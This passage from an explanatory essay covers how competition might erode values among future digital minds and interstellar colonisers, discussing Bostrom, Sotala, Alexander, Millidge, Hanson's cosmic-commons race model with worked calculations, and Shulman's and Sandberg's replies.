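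The scenario also assumes that conscious minds would still have dull work to do. Repetitive tasks with measurable results are the easiest to hand over to a simple module, so the jobs left for whole minds might be the varied ones, in which curiosity and humour are more likely to help. Bostrom's two scenarios therefore partly conflict, because better outsourcing would leave conscious minds with less drudgery, though there may also be fewer conscious minds.

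Bostrom rejects what he calls the Panglossian view, that evolution's past record gives good grounds for expecting it to keep moving in desirable directions. He argues first that the record may owe a lot to luck. Suppose that on 99.9% of the planets where life began, it died out before intelligent observers evolved. Observers on the remaining planets would still look back on a long history of progress, as we do, so our history cannot show that progress was likely. He also argues that even if past progress was nearly inevitable, it might not continue.

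He sees no strong reason for or against assuming that his scenarios are the default. This makes his position hard to refute, because a critic would have to show that modules cannot be standardised or that play will always give agents a competitive advantage. It also gives readers no way to judge how worried they should be.

### Art and play as signals

People do many things that have no direct use, and Bostrom points out that their Pleistocene ancestors did too, so modern wealth cannot be the whole explanation. One evolutionary explanation is costly signalling. Only a healthy peacock can grow and carry an extravagant tail, so the tail is reliable evidence of his health, and peahens have evolved to find it attractive. Jokes, dances and parties may advertise human qualities in the same way. Such a signal works when the display leaves those who have the quality better off on balance and would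 leave fakers worse off. If future minds still have hidden qualities to prove, art and play might survive intense competition.

Bostrom gives three reasons for doubt:

- Many displays in nature serve to attract mates, and minds that reproduce by copying need no mates.
- Better evidence may be available. Lenders already rely more on bank statements than on designer suits and Rolex watches, and in future an auditor might inspect a mind directly and certify what it can do. Faking would still be expensive, but honest signals would be much cheaper than poetry.
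- Costly displays need not be worth anything in themselves. At potlatch ceremonies in the American Northwest, rival Kwakiutl chiefs publicly destroyed vast amounts of wealth.

The point about mates seems the weakest of these, since emulations would still want to impress lenders, employers and allies. Bostrom quotes a writer who counts road systems and Moon landings among the displays by which nations compete for prestige. Auditing is a more serious threat to such displays, since it would replace them and keep their benefit. It might work less well for qualities such as loyalty in a future crisis, for which years of friendship may be better evidence. But an employer could test a copy in a simulated crisis.

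### Spiegelman's monster and an island of rats

The writer Kaj Sotala, in *Technology will destroy human nature*, compares minds that shed their abilities with a molecule that shed its genes. In 1967 the biologist Sol Spiegelman put viral RNA, the strand that carries a virus's genes, into a dish with the raw materials for making copies, then repeatedly moved some of the copies to a fresh dish. The strands no longer had to produce protein coats, so anything they did not need for copying slowed them down, and the fastest copiers took over. According to Sotala, a strand of 4,500 bases had shrunk to 220 after 74 generations. The result became known as Spiegelman's monster.

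Sotala thinks that constraints in bodies, minds and surroundings keep humans within a narrow range of possible minds. As technology loosens these constraints, people may be able to merge their minds, rewrite their desires or hire out their thinking. Whoever drops the traits that the old constraints made useful will outcompete whoever keeps them. Sotala is much gloomier than Bostrom, and expects every attempt to prevent this to fail and humanity to vanish eventually.

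Spiegelman's experiment is good evidence that selection can quickly remove a function that is no longer useful. But his strands were supplied with materials and only had to replicate. A mind that has to earn money to rent its hardware needs abilities that somebody will pay for. One commenter on Sotala's essay made a similar point about Tierra, Thomas Ray's computer simulation of self-copying programs. Ray's original program shrank, and shrank further as parasites evolved, but it too only had to reproduce. Neither case is evidence about which human abilities would become useless.

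Scott Alexander made the best-known general version of the argument in his essay *Meditations on Moloch* (2014). Moloch, a name he takes from a poem by Allen Ginsberg, stands for the way competition produces results that nobody wants. In one of his examples, a few rats reach an island full of food, where they live well and make art. They breed until the island can support no more of them. One sect then gives up art to spend more time looking for food, and slightly fewer of its members die in each generation. Eventually no rat makes art, and any sect that tries to revive it dies out. Alexander concludes that whenever competitors can gain an edge by sacrificing some other value, those who do so prosper. Once they have all done so, nobody has an edge and the value is gone.

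*Moloch Hasn't Won*, by the blogger Zvi, restates the logic in terms of resources. Anyone who optimises hard for one thing and is indifferent to another will by default work against the second, because the second uses resources that could go to the first. Zvi allows for exceptions when people deliberately pursue both, or when the two happen to be connected. Alexander's rats lose their art because he stipulates that it does nothing for survival, but if painting had made rats better at finding food, the painters would have outcompeted the others.

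Alexander also groups together problems that need different solutions. In one of his examples, a country requires everyone to give themselves electric shocks for eight hours a day and to unite to kill anyone who disobeys. Every citizen hates these rules and would gladly agree to abolish them. In his example of rats on an island, by contrast, a sect that cares only about survival would have no reason to accept a treaty protecting art. Carlsmith's distinction between wasteful races and disadvantages that come from the values themselves applies here, and only the rat example illustrates the growth argument.

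The distinction also limits a hopeful reply in Nintil's *Slaying Alexander's Moloch*, which objects that Alexander seems to assume completely selfish agents and suggests that niceness would triumph if they were only 95% selfish. A little generosity could well free the citizens from their shocks, since each need only care slightly about the others. It would help less on the island, because if generous individuals leave fewer descendants, selection will reduce the unselfish 5% too.

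### Values that came out of competition

In *Transcript of Beren Millidge's Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop*, a December 2025 talk in San Diego about worlds with many competing AI systems, Beren Millidge asks why humans have values at all if severe competition destroys them. He argues that Malthusian competition produced human values. Groups whose members cooperate beat isolated individuals, so evolution favoured drives that make cooperation work. Affection and friendship support the exchange of help, and anger makes people punish cheats. Envy helps stop anyone becoming so powerful that they can ignore everyone else. Play and curiosity are ways of exploring. He sees counterparts of these drives in many other animals, and thinks that competing AI systems might develop something similar.

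Millidge explains duty, justice and liberalism in the same way, as cultural inventions that let large groups work together. He says liberal societies outcompeted most others in the 18th and 19th centuries. He also challenges Alexander's favourable view of slack, the spare resources that let people do something other than compete. He argues that slack mostly leads to random change, and since most random changes to a well-adapted design make it worse, the results are strange things that people do not value.

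How a value arose doesn't settle whether it will last, though. Competition may have created the love of music, but people may still need slack to act on it. Bostrom agrees that human inclinations were adaptive in the past but doubts that they will stay adaptive under new conditions, and much of Millidge's talk is about how conditions might change.

In a standard example from game theory, whether cooperating or cheating earns more depends on how likely the agents are to meet again. Suppose two agents each earn 3 when both cooperate and 1 when both cheat, while an agent that cheats a cooperator earns 5. After each deal they meet again with probability w, and an agent that has been cheated never cooperates again. Steady cooperation then earns an average total of 3/(1 − w), while cheating from the start earns 5 + w/(1 − w). Cooperation earns more when w is above one half, but cheating earns more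 in a single deal, where w is zero.

Repeated dealing is one of several conditions on Millidge's list, and he discusses how digital minds might change them.

| Condition | How it supports cooperative values | What could change among digital minds |
|---|---|---|
| Roughly equal power | Coalitions can restrain any single agent | One agent could become stronger than all the others together |
| Gains from trade | Both sides profit from dealing | Minds with a single fixed goal may have little to trade |
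| Risk of deception | Honesty and anger at cheats protect cooperation | Minds that read each other's thoughts may not need such values |
| Repeated dealings and memory | A good reputation pays | Longer lives and better memories could make cooperation stronger |
| Limited computing power | Rules such as "do not steal" save calculation | Minds could work out the best time to cheat in each case |

Some of these changes would increase cooperation while making the values that now sustain it unnecessary. Millidge expects that if minds could read one another perfectly, the world would be highly cooperative and many human values would disappear, and he thinks that might be good.

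In the discussion of Millidge's talk, one commenter objected that Millidge had conflated agents who value friendship for its own sake with agents who behave like friends because it is useful. An agent of the second kind will betray its ally when cooperation stops being useful, as happens in the game above when w falls below one half. Making the behaviour a habit does not help much, because people drop habits easily. For example, the commenter used to ask his parents to drive him places, and stopped soon after the habit no longer served him well. He agreed that slack does not reliably make things better, but denied that competition does either. In his view, no natural force systematically produces goodness, a position he associates with what Carlsmith calls "deep atheism".

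A reply, apparently from Millidge, mostly accepted this. The writer claimed only that competition *can* produce goodness, as it did in human evolution, and granted that future cooperation need not include humans or resemble what people think of as good. Another participant pointed to humans' treatment of other animals, which suggests that cooperation stops where power becomes very unequal.

Friendship could still help a mind compete. A mind that cares about its partners for their own sake will not cheat them even in their last deal, so others have good reason to prefer it if they can inspect its motives. Bostrom suggests, however, that advanced minds might be able to commit themselves permanently and verifiably to an alliance. Such a commitment would reassure partners just as well without affection. Whether selection would favour friendship may therefore depend on which of the two takes fewer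 resources to build into a mind.

### Whether such a future would be bad

Bostrom calls both of his scenarios catastrophic and rejects the idea that the winners would deserve their success because they were fitter. If a plague killed every mammal, the germs would have proved fitter, but nobody would think that made the outcome good.

A future full of hard-working minds is harder to judge than one without conscious beings, which few people would defend. Most of the emulations Hanson describes love their jobs, whereas the workers Bostrom describes do only drab tasks. Hanson judges such futures against the alternative, and he argues against stopping evolution because of the dangers of a static civilisation.

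A commenter on Sotala's essay asked why the present should have special authority. Life now is often hard, and our descendants may think their condition far better than ours. Their approval would be weak evidence that their lives were better, because selection would shape what they approved of as well as how they lived. But evolution also shaped the values people today would use to condemn them. This is a reason for modesty in judging unfamiliar kinds of life, but it does much less to excuse the outsourcing scenario, in which nobody would be left to approve.

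Assadi tries to separate what competition will bring from whether it would be bad. He defines an evolutionary future as one in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen, and says that such a future might still be worth choosing. He notes that futurists disagree about how good life in it would be, and leaves that question to later work.

He does argue that such a future could be an existential catastrophe, a term that covers extinction and any other permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. Evolution largely produced today's world, which contains many good things, but fitness and goodness are different properties, and it would be strange if they always went together. The best possible future might be many times better than a merely good one. If competition led to a future worth a tenth as much as the best one available, most of humanity's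 potential would be lost even if life were better than it is now. So even if Millidge is right that competition would produce friendship and play again, the result could still be a catastrophe in this sense.

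## Hanson's model of a race for unclaimed stars

Emulations and mental modules would compete for work in an economy where almost everything already has an owner. Hanson's model instead describes a race for the cosmic commons, the stars and other resources in space that nobody yet owns. As far as anyone knows, these include everything outside the solar system. The race would reward whoever travelled fastest, and values that slowed travellers down could disappear along the way.

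Astronomers who wrote about alien civilisations had often expected restrained ones to outlast aggressive or growth-driven ones. Michael Papagiannis thought that only civilisations that gave up material growth would survive, so that the galaxy would fill with "stable, highly ethical and spiritual civilizations". Carl Sagan and William Newman argued that aggressive societies would destroy themselves with their own weapons before they could settle much of the galaxy. In the unpublished paper *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, Hanson (1998) treats both views as intuitions and offers a model instead. The idea came from Carl Feynman, who had suggested that selection might determine how frontier colonists eventually behave. The argument would apply to any civilisation that expanded, even if most were peaceful, provided its colonists varied and acted independently.

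### How the race works

The colonisation frontier is the outer edge of a region being settled. In the model, a seed lands at a star and grows into a colony, which launches seeds towards stars farther out. Hanson assumes that the first seed to land owns the star, since it is hard to see how anyone could enforce a claim against ships travelling at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. He also assumes that technology has stopped improving and, initially, that all stars are equally useful. Colonists decide how long to grow before launching, how fast and how far to fly, and how many resources to devote to protecting each seed.

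| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| x | Distance a seed flies from one star to the next |
| T | Time from one landing to the next, including growth and flight |
| v | Speed of a seed in flight |
| h | Hardness of a seed, or how well it withstands the journey |
| R(s) | Resources a colony can spend on seeds after growing for time s, once it has paid for its launchers |
| C | Cost of launching one more seed, which depends on v and h |
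| b | How quickly hazards destroy seeds in flight, which also depends on v and h |
| A(bx) | Number of seeds a colony must launch for one, on average, to survive a flight of distance x |

Of the time T between landings, flight takes x/v, which leaves T − x/v for growth. The expected number of seeds that survive from each colony is therefore

G = R(T − x/v) / (C·A(bx))

The frontier advances by x every T years. Its highest sustainable speed, which Hanson calls w, is the answer to this problem:

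maximise x/T over x, T, v and h, subject to G ≥ 1

A lineage with G below 1 shrinks at every hop, however fast it travels. If G is above 1, its colonies could launch slightly sooner or aim slightly farther and still replace themselves, and any that did so would pull ahead and claim the next stars first. Lineages keep getting faster until none can speed up further without dying out. At that point G equals 1, so on average only one of the seeds a colony launches survives to found a new colony.

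### A worked example

As an example with invented numbers, suppose a seed starts with 1 unit of resources and its colony doubles every year until it reaches 10^15 units, when the star can no longer support fast growth. A new seed takes 1,000 units to build and flies at half the speed of light (0.5c). Hazards destroy about a tenth of the remaining seeds in every light-year, so A = exp(0.1x), with x in light-years.

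1. Growing from 1 unit to 10^15 takes 49.8 doublings, or 49.8 years.
2. At 1,000 units each, the colony can launch 10^12 seeds.
3. One seed survives on average when exp(0.1x) = 10^12, which gives x = 10·ln(10^12), or about 276 light-years.
4. The flight takes about 552.6 years, so T is about 602.4 years.
5. The frontier moves at 276.3/602.4, or about 0.4586c.

At that speed the frontier needs about 218,000 years and 362 hops to cover 100,000 light-years, roughly the width of the Milky Way. The table shows what happens to a lineage that departs from the best strategy but still keeps G at 1.

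| Departure from the best strategy | Seeds launched | Length of hop (light-years) | Speed | Delay over 100,000 light-years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10^12 | 276.3 | 0.4586c | none |
| Diverts 10% of resources to other ends | 9 × 10^11 | 275.3 | 0.4585c | 69 years |
| Diverts 99% of resources to other ends | 10^10 | 230.3 | 0.4512c | 3,600 years |
| Grows 10% more slowly | 10^12 | 276.3 | 0.4545c | 2,000 years |
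| Launches 10 years before growth ends | 9.8 × 10^8 | 207.0 | 0.4561c | 1,200 years |
| Stays 10 years after growth ends | 10^12 | 276.3 | 0.4512c | 3,600 years |

Diverting a tenth of everything a colony produces lowers its speed by only about 0.03%. The reason is that the number of seeds needed rises exponentially with distance, so the distance a colony can reach rises only with the logarithm of its resources. Losing a tenth of the seeds shortens the hop by 10·ln(1/0.9), or about one light-year in 276. In the example, the speed of the frontier obeys

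1/w = 1/v + s/x

where s is the time a colony spends at each star. Diverted resources affect the speed only through x, and only slightly. Extra time at a star raises s directly. Ten idle years at each stop therefore cost as much as throwing away 99% of the colony's resources.

A colony thus loses far more from the time it spends enjoying what it has built than from the resources it uses up. Hanson (1999) made a similar point in *Burning Cosmic Commons*, a mailing-list message, writing that agents tempted to hang behind for a bit get selected out of the frontier.

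### Why a tiny loss still matters

A lineage that diverts 10% of its resources can keep up with the frontier by still flying the full 276 light-years, but then an average of only 0.9 seeds survive from each colony. The lineage loses a tenth of its numbers at the edge with every hop, and after 50 hops about half a percent of it would remain there. Or it can maintain its numbers by making shorter hops, and fall about 70 days further behind with each one. Luck in flight could easily hide one such delay, but luck tends to average out over many hops while the delays add up. As the lineage falls behind, it finds more of the stars ahead already occupied, so a race with enough hops will select against even a small diversion.

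If every colonist diverted the same 10%, the frontier would move a little more slowly and nobody would fall behind. But a single lineage that stopped diverting could match the others' speed and still have 1.11 surviving seeds per colony, so its numbers would grow at every hop. The values that led colonists to divert the 10% would survive only if no lineage stopped diverting or if the race ended early.

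Biologists measure competition between microbes spreading across a dish in a similar way. *Selective sweeps in growing microbial colonies* (2012), which studies how one strain takes over a population, defines a strain's advantage at an expanding frontier as v₁/v₂ − 1, where v₁ and v₂ are the speeds at which the two strains spread. On this measure, a space colony that diverts nothing has an advantage of about 0.03% over one that diverts a tenth. The paper also notes that a mutation that helps cells move could be useful in a dish but harmful in a well-mixed liquid, because moving uses energy. The race for stars and the emulation economy could likewise favour different traits. For example, an emulation that earned well but disliked leaving home would be copied many times on Earth and never reach the frontier.

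Selection can quickly speed up a frontier when the individuals in it differ enough. In Ochocki and Miller (2017), *Rapid evolution of dispersal ability makes biological invasions faster and more variable*, populations of bean beetles spread across uniform artificial landscapes. The experimenters let the beetles that travelled farthest accumulate at the front in some populations and prevented this in others. After ten generations, the first group had spread 8.9% farther. Its progress also varied 41 times as much between populations, which made any single front harder to predict. According to *Increased rates of dispersal of free-ranging cane toads*, field studies have generally relied on less direct evidence than laboratory experiments. The beetle experiment supports the idea that selection favors speed at a frontier, but it doesn't show that selection would pick out differences as small as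 0.03%.

### Hard seeds and late departures

Hanson finds that, with constant mortality, a trillion plain seeds are worth only as much as a million seeds hardened to penetrate twice as far. In the example, doubling hardness changes the mortality to exp(0.05x), and a million such seeds would reach the same 276 light-years. A colony would therefore put up to a million times the resources into each hardened seed. If each one took only ten times the resources, the colony could make 10^11 of them, fly about 507 light-years at a time and move the frontier at about 0.477c. Frontier colonists would presumably put a lot of resources into shielding, repair and other ways to keep seeds alive.

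Collisions with dust could cause this kind of mortality. Sandberg (2018), in *Space races*, calculates the chance that a probe crosses a stretch of space without hitting a dangerous dust grain, and finds that the number of probes needed grows exponentially with distance. The mortality rate depends on the probe's size and the density of the dust, and the example's 0.1 per light-year isn't based on estimates of either. A lower rate would lengthen the hops and leave fewer generations for selection to act on. Sandberg notes that Hanson's argument relies on short hops.

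Hanson also concludes that, if mortality is constant, colonists at the leading edge do not launch seeds until growth at their star has started to slow. While the colony in the example is still doubling every year, one more year of growth adds 6.9 light-years to its next hop. That is more than its average gain of about 5.5 light-years per year over the whole stay, so waiting another year raises the average. Once growth stops, waiting adds nothing to the hop, and the colony should leave at once.

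He suggests applying this to the solar system. Economic growth has tended to speed up over history, so settlers with frontier values would not leave in earnest until that trend reversed. Sandberg's reason to wait is that ships launched later may be faster. A ship covering 100,000 light-years at the frontier speed in the example would arrive about 218 years sooner if it were 0.1% faster, so it could wait almost that long for the improvement and still arrive earlier. Both arguments depend on people wanting to win the race, or at least wanting descendants who do. Someone who only wanted to live near another star could leave much earlier, but would probably be overtaken.

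Hanson assumes that colonists are indifferent to risk, because losses of individual seeds average out across a large lineage. But if mortality is exactly constant, a seed behind the frontier can always do better by flying on to a less crowded region, so no seed ever lands. Hanson calls this result nonsensical and concludes that indifference to risk is a bad approximation in that case. The worked example avoids the problem because it concerns the very edge, where nearly every star is still empty.

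### Life at the edge

Hanson returned to the subject ten years later in *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (2008), a chapter in a collection about the year one million. He supposes that by that year colonists have been racing outwards for hundreds of thousands of years. He expects those on the frontier to live hardscrapple lives, without luxuries, and to use few resources for anything that does not speed up growth or travel. Colonies grow as fast as possible and ignore what happens to the star after their seeds leave. He compares the colonists' lives to those of most wild animals, or of the many humans who have lived at subsistence.

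A seed could be as small as a pollen grain or as large as a battleship, and it might carry one mind or the information to build trillions. Hanson does not know whether a colony would launch ten seeds or ten trillion, but about one would succeed in either case. Colonists would therefore tolerate risks that affect seeds separately, such as collisions, but be warier of risks that could destroy all of a region's seeds at once.

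All the colonies at the leading edge would follow nearly the same strategy, because colonies with slower strategies would already have fallen behind. They would choose similar stars, stay for similar lengths of time and launch similar seeds. Hanson thinks their inhabitants might still attach great importance to the small remaining differences, base group identities on them, and argue about whether a rival's success came from skill or luck.

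Hanson finds it hard to say anything about the colonists' art, languages or minds. His model predicts only how they use time and resources. Values that affect neither could vary freely, so colonists could love different music without falling behind, as long as they spent no time listening to it. Hanson also says that people at the frontier could find value, nobility and happiness. His colonists are more like the emulations who love their jobs than the drudges in Bostrom's all-work-and-no-fun scenario. But the model gives no more reason to expect contentment than misery, because it only constrains what colonists do.

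The frontier is also curved, so each new generation has slightly more space to fill, and the round version of the model needs more than one survivor per colony. Hanson says colonists would slow down to allow for this, but the effect soon becomes tiny in the worked example. When the frontier is 10,000 light-years from home, expanding the sphere by one hop takes about 5.6% more colonies, which shortens the hop by about half a light-year. At the edge of the galaxy, colonists would have to slow down much more, because useful stars become scarce faster than the hazards between them do.

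Even colonists using the best possible strategy would often fall behind through bad luck. If competition had been mild, Hanson expects those behind the edge to behave much like those at the edge, but more randomly. If competition had been intense, it would have favoured colonists who were good at catching up. They would gamble on very fast seeds to regain the lead, since a moderate speed would leave them behind. Because they would face more rivals, they would also have to settle for worse stars and devote more resources to observing, fighting and manoeuvring.

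Competition might even produce cooperation at the frontier. Hanson describes "threads" of related colonies that follow the same path outwards, keep outsiders away and avoid sending two seeds to the same star. Threads that did this well would slowly take over more of the frontier. This fits Millidge's argument that competition between groups rewards cooperation within them, although here the cooperation would serve speed and need not extend beyond the thread.

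### What the frontier leaves behind

Most of the settled region would eventually lie far behind the frontier, so the values there matter more than the values at the edge. Hanson changed his mind about what those regions would be like.

In 1998 Hanson compared the wave of colonists to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves the slow-burning tree trunks. Colonists who had fallen behind would hurry after the frontier instead of building lasting civilisations, and most of the resources that supported fast growth would be used up. He used this to explain why astronomers see no sign of aliens. A wave could have passed long ago, missing a few places like the solar system and leaving starlight and dust clouds untouched because they would take too long to exploit. In his 1999 message he suggested that if seeds grew faster in comets than in asteroids, a region might have many asteroids but few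 comets after the wave passed.

Hal Finney, another member of the mailing list, objected to this explanation, pointing out that a second wave could specialise in living off whatever the first had left. Hanson agreed and added that there might be a third and a fourth. Another correspondent suggested that mutations would turn some pioneers into squatters, and Hanson (1998) replied that this sounded plausible but that he had not modelled it. The 1998 paper does allow for slower waves with different preferences. In it, Hanson calculates that a second wave from the same origin, moving at less than 79% of the first wave's speed, would reach less than half the volume the first reached, since 0.79³ is about 0.49.

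By 2008 Hanson thought some colonists would probably stay behind. If a launch left a little capital unspent, the people who remained could give up on the race and develop the star. Even if this happened at only a few rare stars, the settlers there could build up their resources and then send seeds to the empty stars around them. Regions that would otherwise have been "dead and empty" would then become "lively and full".

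If each colony in the worked example left behind a millionth of its resources when it launched, its settlers would have 10^9 units, a billion times what the original seed arrived with. This would delay the lineage by only about six hours over 100,000 light-years. The settlers would have to live on resources that take too long to exploit to be useful to frontier colonists, but they would be in no hurry. Hanson therefore says that competition at the frontier selects only weakly against leaving settlers.

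Hanson expects an established colony to be very hard to conquer, so the first settlers at a star would keep it. The mix of values in a region would then depend on how common each type of colonist had been at the frontier and how often it had left settlers. Suppose 99% of frontier colonies are rushers, who leave settlers at one star in 1,000, and 1% are homesteaders, who leave settlers at every star. Of 100,000 stars that the frontier colonises, rushers would leave settlers at 99 and homesteaders at 1,000. If the settlers then filled the empty stars at equal rates, the homesteaders would end up with about 91% of the region.

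This is probably the most hopeful part of the model for anyone who wants to keep their values, because an agent could race like everyone else and leave faithful caretakers at each stop. But its lineage would first have to stay at the frontier. Hanson also expects the settlers' behaviour to be somewhat arbitrary, because it depends on hard-to-predict details of how frontier colonists' inclinations arise and vary. Arbitrary values are no more likely than selected ones to match the values of whoever started the expansion.

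Competition would also continue after the frontier had passed. Hanson leaves aside which kinds of settler would eventually do best, though he expects that local selection might favour some of them. *After the games are over*, a modelling study of species whose ranges expand, gives a partial answer for animals. When moving quickly is a disadvantage in crowded conditions, slow types eventually replace the fast types that colonised an area. When it is a disadvantage only at low densities, or not at all, the outcome is more complicated, and fast types can spread back from newly invaded areas. Settlers might similarly come to value speed less, but what replaced it would depend on what succeeded in a full region.

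### What the model needs

In the 2008 chapter, Hanson says his approach is reasonable only if personalities vary enough and are stable enough from one generation to the next, and if colonisation lasts for enough generations. Without stability, the descendants of the fastest colonists would be no faster than anybody else's. A lineage that values speed therefore has to keep at least that value, and selection helps by removing the branches that lose it.

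Hanson thinks the race might need only one or two colonists at the start who are determined to win at any cost, followed by enough generations. If colonists merely inherited habits, such as launching after a fixed number of years, the model could still predict their average behaviour but would do badly at predicting how they adapted to crowding or poor stars. A government strong enough to give every colonist nearly the same personality could prevent the race, but Hanson thinks it would have to act before fast-moving colonists got out of reach.

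Hanson also assumes that coordinating several stars brings few gains in productivity, though he admits that economies of scale have recently let humans living well behind frontiers compete effectively with frontier settlers. One of Sandberg's calculations gives a reason to doubt this assumption. A group with 80% of a solar system's resources sets out at 0.83c for a target 200 light-years away and arrives after 240 years. A weaker group that could manage only 0.55c first spends some years gathering resources from nearby stars, then pools them for a faster trip and arrives after 214 years. If pooling works on that scale, the race would still reward speed, but large groups that could coordinate and share might win it instead of the leanest colony. The advantage of pooling would shrink if converting the new stars' resources into fuel took too long.

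Hanson puts at least a 5% chance on his assumptions applying well to at least 5% of humanity's descendants in a million years. He does not derive this probability, and "well" is open to interpretation. Applying to 5% of descendants is more demanding than it sounds, because a model of the frontier covers only a thin shell. If people were spread evenly through an expanding sphere, the outermost 1.7% of its radius would contain 5% of them. He says he isn't praising this future or warning against it, and that whether it repels or attracts him must depend on which other futures are realistic.

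## How much a coloniser loses by carrying values, and how much a race wastes

In Hanson's model, a lineage that diverts a tenth of its resources vanishes from the frontier if the race has enough hops. The model does not show how much speed a coloniser must give up to keep its values, or how much of the cosmic commons would survive the race. These are separate quantities, since colonisers could keep their values and still have to burn most of what they claimed to keep up with their rivals.

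### The weight of a purpose

Carl Shulman, a researcher who writes about the long-run future, argued in his September 2012 blog post "Spreading happiness to the stars seems little harder than just spreading" that a coloniser would lose almost nothing by carrying values. He imagines two neighbouring civilisations that start colonising an otherwise empty universe at about the same time. The Eudaimonians want to turn star systems into large numbers of people leading rich, happy lives. The Locusts only want to expand as fast as possible.

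Shulman's Eudaimonians expand at nearly the maximum speed until they reach the most distant galaxies they can, and only then spend resources on good lives. While expanding, they behave almost exactly like Locusts, so the only extra thing they must carry is the instruction to eventually stop expanding and do something else.

Both sides would send von Neumann probes, machines that travel to a star and build copies of themselves there. Each probe needs software, star charts and a library of technology. Shulman thinks these might take up many exabytes (an exabyte is a billion gigabytes), and that instructions to create welfare later might add a billionth to that. The engines, shielding and manufacturing equipment probably weigh far more than the data, so he supposes that the instructions might slow the probe by one part in a trillion. Over 10 billion light-years, the Eudaimonians would fall 0.01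 light-years behind the Locusts, which near the speed of light means arriving about four days later.

Shulman expects chance to outweigh such a small difference, because distances between stars vary and meteorites destroy some probes. If random delays gave each side's arrival time at a galaxy a standard deviation of one year, the Eudaimonians, four days behind on average, would still arrive first about 49.7% of the time.

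### Where the race ends

Shulman notes that if the two civilisations started 10 light-years apart and raced for a trillion trillion light-years, even a one-trillionth difference in speed would let the faster one enclose the slower and take virtually everything.

The real universe does not have that much room. Space is expanding at an accelerating rate, and distant galaxies recede from us faster than nearby ones do. Nothing launched today could ever reach a galaxy beyond a certain distance, even at the speed of light. Sandberg puts the limit at about 4.7 billion parsecs, or 15 billion light-years, in coordinates that expand along with space. He expects galaxy clusters that gravity does not bind together to lose all contact within about 100 billion years.

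A simplified calculation shows how small the speed penalty must be. Treat space as static out to this limit, let probes fly in straight lines, and give each star to whoever arrives first. Let D be the distance between the two home systems, ε the fraction by which the Eudaimonians are slower, and R the radius of the reachable region. The Eudaimonians win every point whose distance from them is less than 1 − ε times its distance from the Locusts. These points fill a sphere about D/ε across, with the Eudaimonians' home near its edge. As long as D/ε is at least R, their share of the reachable region is

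share = 1/2 − 3Rε/(8D)

and once D/ε is smaller than R, their share is (D/(2εR))³. The table takes D as 10 light-years.

| Speed penalty | Eudaimonians' share of the reachable region |
|---|---|
| 1 in a trillion | 49.9% |
| 1 in 100 billion | 49.4% |
| 1 in 10 billion | 44% |
| 1 in a billion | 3.4% |
| 1 in 100 million | 0.003% |

Shulman's guess could thus be ten times too low without much harm to the argument, but the argument fails if the guess is a thousand times too low. Civilisations that start farther apart can tolerate larger penalties, because only the ratio ε/D matters. Rivals who leave from the same solar system start almost no distance apart, so in this calculation a penalty of a trillionth is enough to lose nearly everything. Those who keep their values then depend on random delays for a fair chance.

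### Delay, patience and refusal

A commenter on Carlsmith's talk raised a concern unrelated to weight. A race to launch early could disadvantage people who want more time to reflect or prepare safeguards before sending anything out.

The same simplified geometry gives a rough estimate of this loss. If the two sides start a distance D apart and travel at the same speed v, but the Eudaimonians leave t years later, their share of distant space is (1 − vt/D)/2. At 10 light-years apart and speeds close to that of light, a one-year delay leaves them 45% and a five-year delay leaves them 25%. A ten-year delay leaves them nothing, because the Locusts reach their home system by the time they leave. Reflection could therefore lose the Eudaimonians far more space than carrying the instructions would.

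Shulman proposes a way around this. A probe could be told to obey orders sent later, behind the frontier, instead of being given a description of a good life. A civilisation could then launch immediately and radio its conclusions about the good life when it reached any. The probes would have to hold their stars in reserve until the orders arrived, and still recognise whose orders to obey.

In the comments on Shulman's post, Hanson agreed that colonists who controlled a large part of the initial frontier could end up with a large part of the unburned resources, if they first competed as aggressively as everyone else and used a star only when it was too far behind the frontier to help them compete. But he said this would take "a lot of foresight and self-control". Someone, presumably Shulman, replied that programming self-control into a probe is a different problem from finding a human with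 that much patience. That is reasonable for a single probe. It is harder to say whether the program would survive billions of years of copying, though Shulman and Bostrom both think that digital copying could be almost free of random errors.

Another commenter, who thought happiness-spreading probes might be rare, asked who would fund them, since a mutation-proof goal of creating happiness elsewhere would not benefit the builder and plain replicators would be easier to make. Shulman answered that sending the first seeds requires mobilising huge resources, and that Locust replicators are not an exciting cause to rally around. Probes with a purpose could defend their makers, return information or ship back materials. He suggested that within our galaxy, a journey of many millions of years could bring home a mass like Jupiter's while using only a moderate part of it as fuel. His answer explains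 why people might prefer to fund probes with a purpose, but that purpose need not be happiness. The commenter pointed out that investors might prefer private digital utopias containing other minds who suffered.

The commenter also doubted that settlers could hold their stars without spending everything on defence. Shulman thought the great distances between stars would help. Defence might rule out very slow plans, such as extracting a star's energy over trillions of years, but settlers could at least use the energy quickly for computation. Finally, the commenter worried that the probes might be sentient, and that each one that ran out of energy might then feel something like starvation. Shulman replied that most of a probe would be fuel, engines and shielding, with little room for computation. The commenter conceded that he might have been somewhat too pessimistic.

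A stronger objection is that Eudaimonians would refuse to burn some resources that Locusts would burn for speed. Shulman expects Locusts who fell behind to try anything that might help those in front. They might dismantle solar systems to build rockets with a one in ten trillion chance of catching the frontier, or take apart clusters of galaxies to build telescopes whose observations would speed up the leaders very slightly. Eudaimonians would do this only while they expected to gain more than they burned. They would have no reason to burn the last systems they colonised, and could cut back well before that, since each gain in speed wins fewer new colonies as the universe fills.

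Before that point, the Eudaimonians could lose territory by holding back. Carlsmith describes a Locust that burns an entire galaxy to reach the next one 1% faster. Eudaimonians who refused to do the same would lose the next galaxy, and if they did it at every step they would have little left at the end. The trillionth counts only the weight of the instructions, so Shulman's conclusion holds only if burning vast resources adds very little speed.

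### What speed costs

Sandberg worked out this relationship for a civilisation at the limits of technology. Suppose it has a mass R available, turns a fraction f of it into probes of mass m, and converts the rest entirely into energy to launch them. It gets fR/m probes. Accelerating one of them takes energy (γ − 1)mc², where γ is the factor by which relativity multiplies a moving object's energy. Setting the energy needed equal to the energy available gives

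(γ − 1)·fR·c² = (1 − f)·R·c²

so that γ = 1/f. Since v = c·√(1 − 1/γ²), the speed of the probes is

v = c·√(1 − f²)

| Fraction of mass made into probes (f) | Mass turned into energy per kilogram of probe | Speed | Time behind a light beam over 100,000 light-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 kg | 0.866c | 15,500 years |
| 0.1 | 9 kg | 0.995c | 500 years |
| 0.01 | 99 kg | 0.99995c | 5 years |

Going from the first row to the second takes an extra 8 kg of fuel per kilogram of probe and saves about 15,000 years, while going from the second to the third takes another 90 kg and saves only about 500 years.

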